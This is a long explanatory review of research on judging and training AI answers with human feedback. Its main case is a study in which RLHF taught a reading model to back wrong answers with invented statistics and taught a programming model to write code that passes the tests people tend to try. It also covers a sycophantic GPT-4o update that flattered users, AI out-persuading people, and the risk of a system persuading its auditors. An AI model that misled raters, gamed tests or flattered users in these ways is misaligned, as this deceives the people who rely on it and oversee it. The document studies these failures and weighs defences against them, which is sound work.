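For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

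Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had given all candidates ten practice items and dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless.

Each person had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage on the screen, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

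| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | +14.3 points |

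People approved the models' answers more often after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, people's verdicts became less accurate than random guessing. The scoring may have contributed to this, because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so a person who was unsure about a correct answer was marked wrong.

Between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors after RLHF, depending on the task and reward, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The raters didn't try less hard on the later outputs. Those judging reading answers used their full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

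The raters' comments suggest that after RLHF, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. Before RLHF, it often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by arguing for one option and then the other. Afterwards, it backed one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

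The programming model learned to write programs that passed the kind of test people tend to try. After RLHF, one of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the problem's full set. Its program from before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their own tests.

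The raters judged one output at a time, so these error rates don't measure how well they would choose between two outputs. But if people accept a wrong answer because it sounds right, a reward model trained on their judgements will favour similar answers.

### Objections to the experiment

Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so three minutes isn't long enough. Someone with more time might have caught many of the invented quotations. But the three-minute limit is realistic for some uses of human feedback. Wen and colleagues note that people who vote on public sites may spend only about a minute on an answer.

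The raters were also not very accurate to begin with. Before RLHF, they misjudged about 40% of the reading answers, and they would have misjudged 50% by guessing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare raters of different ability, and that people who give more detailed feedback than "right" or "wrong" might be harder to mislead.

The most serious objection is to how they trained the reading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could score an argument on whether it sounded right but not on whether it was true to the passage.

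The model in training usually couldn't find the answer either, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified about 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model trained on Arena votes, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and told it to reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. Most of this gain came from the full passage. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

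Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the reward model's lack of information as part of the design, since real evaluators can't check everything. But the raters in the experiment had the passage, even if they couldn't read all of it in three minutes, so a reward model without it is a poor substitute for them.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with only one of the three rewards. They didn't ask people to judge the new answers, so mistakes might have become more convincing even as they became rarer. Suppose people accepted 47% of the wrong answers before the corrected training and 70% after it, as in the original experiment. The share of all cases in which they accepted a wrong answer would still fall from about 24% to about 20%, because the model would make fewer mistakes.

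The programming result has a similar but smaller weakness. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Most of the descriptions were complete, but nobody has repeated this part of the experiment without the limits.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. They then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. People were also much less likely to accept mistakes than after the original training.

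This comparison suggests that the problem is the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Chandna and colleagues would agree. The dispute is about whether real developers use rewards as poor as those in the reading task.

Because the better reward didn't depend on the reading model's arguments, those arguments were often unconvincing, and raters frequently answered that they weren't sure. Users who wanted only the right answer would still have been better off, but those who needed to know why it was right might not have been.

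### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that companies have trained misleading behaviour into real products by optimizing for users' ratings. The best-documented example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which the company released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

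OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update, which combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. These included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In the invented example's terms, the company had put more weight on surface appeal.

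OpenAI's checks before the release were of several kinds:

- **Standard tests** of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk.
- **A trial with a small number of users** also looked good. OpenAI uses such trials to compare users' ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use each version.
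- **Expert testers** didn't identify sycophancy explicitly, but some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

The company released the new version despite the experts' doubts because users liked it. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The trial with users was unlikely to catch this mistake because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well in a trial that counts them. A developer needs a test that measures something other than this kind of judgement to find out whether the reward is misleading.

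OpenAI wrote this account within a week of withdrawing the update and called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It also didn't measure whether users were worse off.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is still a judgement, but people make it after seeing some of the consequences. Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude suggest that this change may help mainly when users can see what went wrong.

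OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model whose behaviour seemed wrong even if users liked it in trials.

### Human preferences beside other rewards

Developers now combine human preferences with other signals. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. It said the weight of each signal shapes the resulting model, but didn't give the weights.

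Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 first learned from large amounts of text. Further training then aimed to make it an effective assistant that acts on the values the company sets out in a document called Claude's constitution.

Some training still uses preferences, however. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training text as including "preference data used during reinforcement learning". That phrase could refer to preferences from people, AI models or both, and we can't tell from it how much they influenced the model.

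Rewards that a program can verify avoid some of the problems with people's judgement. A wrong answer to a maths question gets no credit for sounding confident. But a reward for correct answers may do little to improve the explanations that accompany them, as the unconvincing arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment illustrate. This kind of reward also can't be used for personal advice.

For such tasks, researchers have turned to written criteria, often called rubrics. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion instead of giving a general impression. Researchers often still rely on people's preferences to decide which criteria are good.

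*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes criteria for judging long research reports, tailored to each request. The model earns a reward when its criteria rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. An AI judge's rating of the criteria provides a second reward, but only the first comes directly from human comparisons.

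*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the idea to tasks with no known solution to check answers against. Its method trains the model that writes the criteria and the judge that applies them, and rewards both for predicting which answer in a pair was preferred.

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the criteria are for emotional support. Each belongs to a broader dimension, and the model that writes them also decides how much each dimension matters. An AI judge scores two replies on every criterion, and the model earns

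reward = sum over dimensions of weight × average of tanh((score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply) / τ)

The function tanh keeps each criterion's contribution between −1 and 1, and τ sets how large a score difference counts as decisive. The reward is highest when the reply that people preferred scores clearly higher on the criteria. The method also rewards correct formatting and putting the dimensions in a suitable order.

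If people prefer replies that take their side in a quarrel, all three methods could learn criteria that reward taking sides. One advantage of written criteria over an ordinary reward model is that a developer can read them, notice that one rewards flattery and remove it. That works only if she recognizes the problem, which may be harder when a criterion sounds reasonable, such as "validates the user's feelings".

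### Raters who can be convinced

Training on human judgements becomes riskier if models can talk people into believing things. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current models do this. In their main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. An AI model or a person then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they rated their agreement again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

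Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After some of the debaters had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said, they still raised agreement by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12.

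People didn't seem to notice which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with their being persuaded.

If raters respond the same way, training on their judgements would teach a model to make more claims without making them more accurate. People also rated the limited models about 12 points lower for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned. A developer who asked people which conversation was more informative would probably have favoured the models that made more claims.

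But the people in these experiments weren't hired to find errors or comparing two answers. Raters with a search engine and enough time might do better. Hackenburg and colleagues also told the models to persuade people by giving them information, so the experiments show what models can do on request rather than what RLHF has taught them. And changing one's mind after hearing 37 claims isn't necessarily a mistake if most of them are true.

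The researchers also worry about people who audit AI systems, since a system with harmful aims could try to persuade its auditors. An auditor who relies only on talking to the system would be in much the same position as the people in the experiments.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Developers usually collect preference judgements right after people read an answer, when it is likely to be most convincing.

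## Can the judgements be improved, or replaced by measured results?

Developers can try to create the conditions under which people judge AI answers well. Style control corrects votes after people have cast them, and wording that matches a model's real confidence helps readers judge whether an answer is right. Developers can also show people the case against an answer, let them see the result before they judge, give them AI assistance or hire experts. Most of these remedies have helped in at least one experiment, though usually only a little. Measuring results directly avoids raters' mistakes, but it costs more and is impossible for some tasks.

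### Showing people both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people judge an answer more accurately when they also see arguments against it. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but could rarely solve the problems. They decided whether answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for each right decision. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong.

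One group of 25 people saw only the answer. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answer with either an argument that it was right, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an answer), or a summary of that trace.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
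| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The study is too small to support this. The two-sided group was 6.6 points more accurate than the answer-only group, but each group made only about 200 judgements, so the margin of error on that difference is nearly 10 points. An experiment would need about 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6.6-point difference.

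The results don't support the word "only" even if we take them at face value. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw just the answer. For yes-or-no judgements, the discrimination score used earlier becomes

discrimination = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

This comes to 0.53 for the answer alone and 0.60 for both the two-sided explanations and the reasoning trace. But people who saw the trace accepted more answers of every kind than people who saw the two-sided explanations, which would be an advantage with a model that is usually right.

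People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their effect. They were most likely to say the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer and least likely to say this of the reasoning traces, although people who saw the traces judged slightly more accurately. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time.

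A model that has to argue against a correct answer may also produce weak objections. Given one correct solution to an integral, the model listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, but didn't find any in the solution. A reader who can't check the working may still doubt the answer because of such a list.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) clearly showed this drawback in an earlier experiment. In it, 80 people checked claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages, and its one-sided explanations were right about 78% of the claims.

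| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Arguments on both sides made people much less likely to accept GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts, but also more likely to reject its correct ones. Across all the claims, people would have been right about 69% of the time with arguments on both sides and 74% with one-sided explanations. The Wikipedia passages did about as well as the one-sided explanations overall and misled people less, but reading them took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of 1.

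In Si and colleagues' experiment, two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 21 points over one-sided ones where the model was wrong and lowered it by 14 where it was right. If believing a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, two-sided explanations therefore help only when the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. If it does five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 12%. In Palod and colleagues' results, the threshold with equal harm is 36%, so their choice to make half of the answers wrong favoured the two-sided explanations.

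Showing people evidence instead of an argument may also help. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people didn't follow wrong advice more often with explanations built from relevant extracts of the evidence than with no explanation. It also warns that someone could choose the extracts to mislead people.

### Judging after the result is known

People who judge an answer before using it have to predict what it will do for them, and a model can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating after the result. Waiting for real results would be slow and sometimes harmful, so their method simulates them. In their main example, a chatbot advises shoppers:

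1. A simulated shopper who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding out whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. An AI judge compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
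5. The developer trains the chatbot on these picks in the usual way.

For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot without step 3, so the judge had only the information the chatbot had given the shopper. This chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. During training, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' actual benefit fell.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot, now based on Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. They measured benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

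| Measure | Trained on judgements before the result | Trained on judgements after the simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before people learned the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after they learned it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one gave them much better advice. After learning the result, they rated the better one clearly higher. This is strong evidence that knowing the result can improve judgements, at least when the result is as plain as whether a television has 8K resolution.

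The evidence about training is more limited. An AI judge supplied all the preferences used to train both chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show that real shoppers' ratings would have taught a chatbot to lie. The participants also relied on the chatbot for information that a real shopper could look up, and the test covered only ten shopping scenarios.

The method also depends on the simulation. Liang and colleagues point out that if the simulator never sees what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't make a simulated result look better by exaggerating. This removes the reward for deception but doesn't make the simulation accurate. A table contained the right answer for the televisions, but for advice on a family quarrel, the simulator would have to predict how a particular sister will react to an apology. If it wrongly assumes that sisters usually forgive, the model will learn to recommend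 apologies that fail.

Even real results don't always correct people's ratings, as the thumbs up from Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs suggest.

### Letting AI models debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, ideally exposing each other's false claims, and a person decides who is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on factual claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser arguing for a randomly chosen side.

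People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to the single adviser. Debate had a large advantage among people with mainstream views (71% against 56%), but its advantage among sceptics (69% against 64%) could be due to chance.

The single adviser set a low standard, because it was wrong about half the time. When it contradicted people who had been right, about half of them changed their minds. A real chatbot that is usually right would mislead fewer people. The experiment also had no group that searched the web for the same time, about 11 minutes per claim, so we can't tell whether a debate is the best use of that time.

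Debate also improved people's confidence judgements. Rahman and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to the single adviser. They were still overconfident, especially when more than 80% sure.

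*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The study included several experiments, with 507 people in total, on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well. About half started with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 50% with the single adviser.

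This improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The reported percentages imply that about 92 people read these debates and 80 had the single adviser. With groups of that size, the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct.

Combining judgements after the debate helped more. In votes that gave more weight to confident people, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. People who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, but only 28% of the judgements were that confident. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after).

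Carro and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with disappointing results. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they couldn't see in full. Debates worked better when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage, they weren't consistently better than having the judge answer without a debate. In another study, debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at recognizing the right answer.

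That last condition matters for choosing between plans. Two debaters can argue about whether a plan contains a mistake, but neither knows whether the plan's user will miscount the letters in "Jessica" or get a useless page from a search engine. Unless the debaters can predict such things better than people can, the judge may only be choosing between two confident guesses.

### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults and leaves the decision to the person. Current systems can find many faults. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best single system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers.

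Overlooked omissions are a serious problem for people who want to use an answer. A medical answer can contain only true statements and still leave out the most important warning. Litvak also didn't count false alarms. A critic that finds 71 real errors in 80 complaints saves a rater time, but one that makes 1,000 complaints to find the same 71 errors could waste it.

*ExCritique* (2026) tested an interface for criticizing AI explanations and found that people identified a larger number of problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool. This is encouraging, but people could also find more problems by becoming more critical of everything, so a full test of whether the interface improves judgement would also count how often they rejected good explanations.

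The form of assistance also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with help from an AI model. Raters who saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on the cases the model got wrong. Seeing two such outputs with opposite verdicts seemed to reduce this problem.

When everyone reads the same critique, their mistakes can also become more alike. In a study from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a scientific paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The study is too small to prove much, but it raises the possibility that the critique anchored the ratings. If so, averaging the ratings would no longer remove much error.

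### Expert raters

Experts are most useful for judging whether an answer is correct. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time on problems they said they could solve immediately, and 47% of the time on those they said they couldn't solve. This difference is much larger than that between any two kinds of explanation, though people reported their own ability and the familiar problems may have been easier.

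Expert reviewers still miss mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. In some comments, they said an AI reviewer had found a problem that no other reviewer had raised. So even when a developer can afford experts, it may be worth giving them an AI critic, preferably after they have formed their own opinion.

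Knowing the subject doesn't necessarily make a rater better at predicting how much an answer will help someone else. In the StudentBench study, expert tutors clearly preferred some models to others, but there was no detectable difference in what students learned from them. Experts already understand the material, so they may not notice the step that will confuse a beginner.

Experts may share some of the public's biases. The lawyers in the JudgmentBench study tended to favour longer documents, and Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured longer answers, but the researchers in SciArena had no such preference. Because these studies differ in many ways besides the raters' expertise, we can't tell how far expertise protects people from surface features. Finding out would require giving experts and novices the same pairs of answers and then measuring which answers helped.

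### Measuring results instead

Planorama cost $4,000 for 300 pairs of plans, or about $13 a pair, and still often misidentified the better plan. More reliable results would have cost far more. If two plans succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of users each plan needs for the experiment to identify the better one 95% of the time is roughly

users per plan = 2.7 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

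If two plans succeed 90% and 80% of the time, finding out which is better takes 68 users per plan, compared with about eight in Planorama. For questions that take people at most three minutes, at around $1 a use, testing all 300 pairs this way would cost about $41,000, and testing 10,000 pairs to train a model would cost $1.4 million. If the plans succeed 90% and 85% of the time, each needs about 235 users.

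Comparing two models overall takes far fewer trials than comparing their answers question by question. If people succeed 90% of the time with one model's plans and 80% with another's, about 200 uses of each model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every use involves a different question. A developer could therefore use people's preferences to guide training, then measure results before releasing the new version. This could show that the version people liked more was less useful, though not which answers caused the problem.

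A developer could also measure results for a few hundred pairs to learn where raters go wrong. If raters choose well between maths plans but badly between search plans, the developer could keep using their judgements for maths and measure results only for search. A developer who combines results with votes in a single score, as SMART does, needs to give the results enough weight to change the outcome.

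Measured results can be too narrow to train on. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing two easy tests, which proved a poor reward. A tutor trained only on the next day's test scores might likewise teach tricks for the test. Choosing a measure for people who haven't agreed to it also raises the problem of paternalism again.

Measured results are harder to use when they take years to arrive. If researchers waited five years to see how a model's career advice had worked out, the developer would probably have replaced the model long before then. The developer can measure something earlier instead, such as how many job applications a person sends, but then has to assume that more applications lead to a better job.

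### What an explanation can be worth

Before paying for an experiment, a developer can estimate how much there is to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose treating an explanation as information for a particular decision. The researcher lists the possible actions, the facts that determine which action is best, and the payoff for each combination. Three differences then show what an explanation could do and what it does:

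possible gain = best average payoff using all available information − best average payoff knowing only how common each outcome is

gain left for people = best average payoff using all available information − best average payoff obtainable from people's unaided decisions

actual gain = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

Guo and colleagues consider a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. They assign a payoff of 1 to a biopsy that finds disease, 0 to an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 to no biopsy. In their hospital data, an ideal decision-maker who used everything known about each patient would get a payoff about 0.12 higher than one who knew only how common the disease was. If that difference had been close to zero, there would have been little reason to test explanations for this decision.

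An explanation computed from the patient's data and the model's prediction would not help an ideal decision-maker, who could already draw every useful conclusion from that information. Such an explanation can help only people who fail to use all the information they have, so even a true and detailed one may be useless to someone who has already noticed what it points out.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two older experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that had influenced an AI model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so a large part of the benefit may not have come from the information in the highlights. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost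 no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The researchers say their method would have predicted this failure.

The same reasoning applies to Palod and colleagues' problems. Half of the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted every answer would be right 50% of the time, and an explanation could raise that by up to 50 percentage points. If the model were right 95% of the time, accepting every answer would score 95%, and even a perfect explanation could add only 5 points. The explanation might still be worth having if each mistake had serious consequences.

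For a choice between two outputs, the gain over picking at random is

gain = (ranking accuracy − 0.5) × difference in benefit between the outputs

If the better plan raises a user's chance of success by 10 points, a user who picks it 60% of the time gains an average of 1 point over choosing at random. A remedy that raised the user's accuracy to 80% would add 2 more points. That gain wouldn't justify an 11-minute debate before one short maths question, but it might justify the debate if the developer used the judgement to train a model for millions of people.

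The method requires a payoff and data from cases where somebody knows the right answer. It therefore works best for medical tests, fact-checking and similar decisions. When people disagree about what a good outcome is, the calculation can only show how the value of an explanation changes with the payoff they choose.

### When nobody can check the result

Some requests, such as for advice on whether to leave a marriage or how to plan a career, have no result that a rater or developer can check. Developers therefore can't measure the result of each answer, and simulated results are least suitable here because nobody can compare them with real ones. Developers can still compare two versions of a model in a randomized trial by asking many people about their well-being later, but this can't show whether a particular person got good advice.

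Arguments for and against are a better fit, particularly when a decision is hard to reverse. Someone who wrongly rejects advice to quit her job can usually quit next month, but if she wrongly accepts it, she may not get the job back. In such cases, two-sided explanations can be worth having even if the model is usually right. They might also make flattery less effective, because the user would see the case against her own side of a quarrel. However, neither Si and colleagues nor Palod and colleagues tested personal advice.

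Debates, critics and experts can help with the checkable parts of such an answer. An employment lawyer can say whether resigning would forfeit a bonus, and an AI critic may find a contradiction in the advice. Neither can settle whether the user would be happier elsewhere. Raters could judge the facts and reasoning separately from the recommendation, so that a developer doesn't trust the raters' guess about the user's future as much as their verdict on the facts.

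Developers can also test a remedy on similar requests whose results are known. For career advice, they could use past cases in which people later reported what they did and how it went. If raters who see both sides pick the more successful advice more often than raters who see one side, developers have some reason to use the same method for new requests. But people who report back may differ from those who don't.
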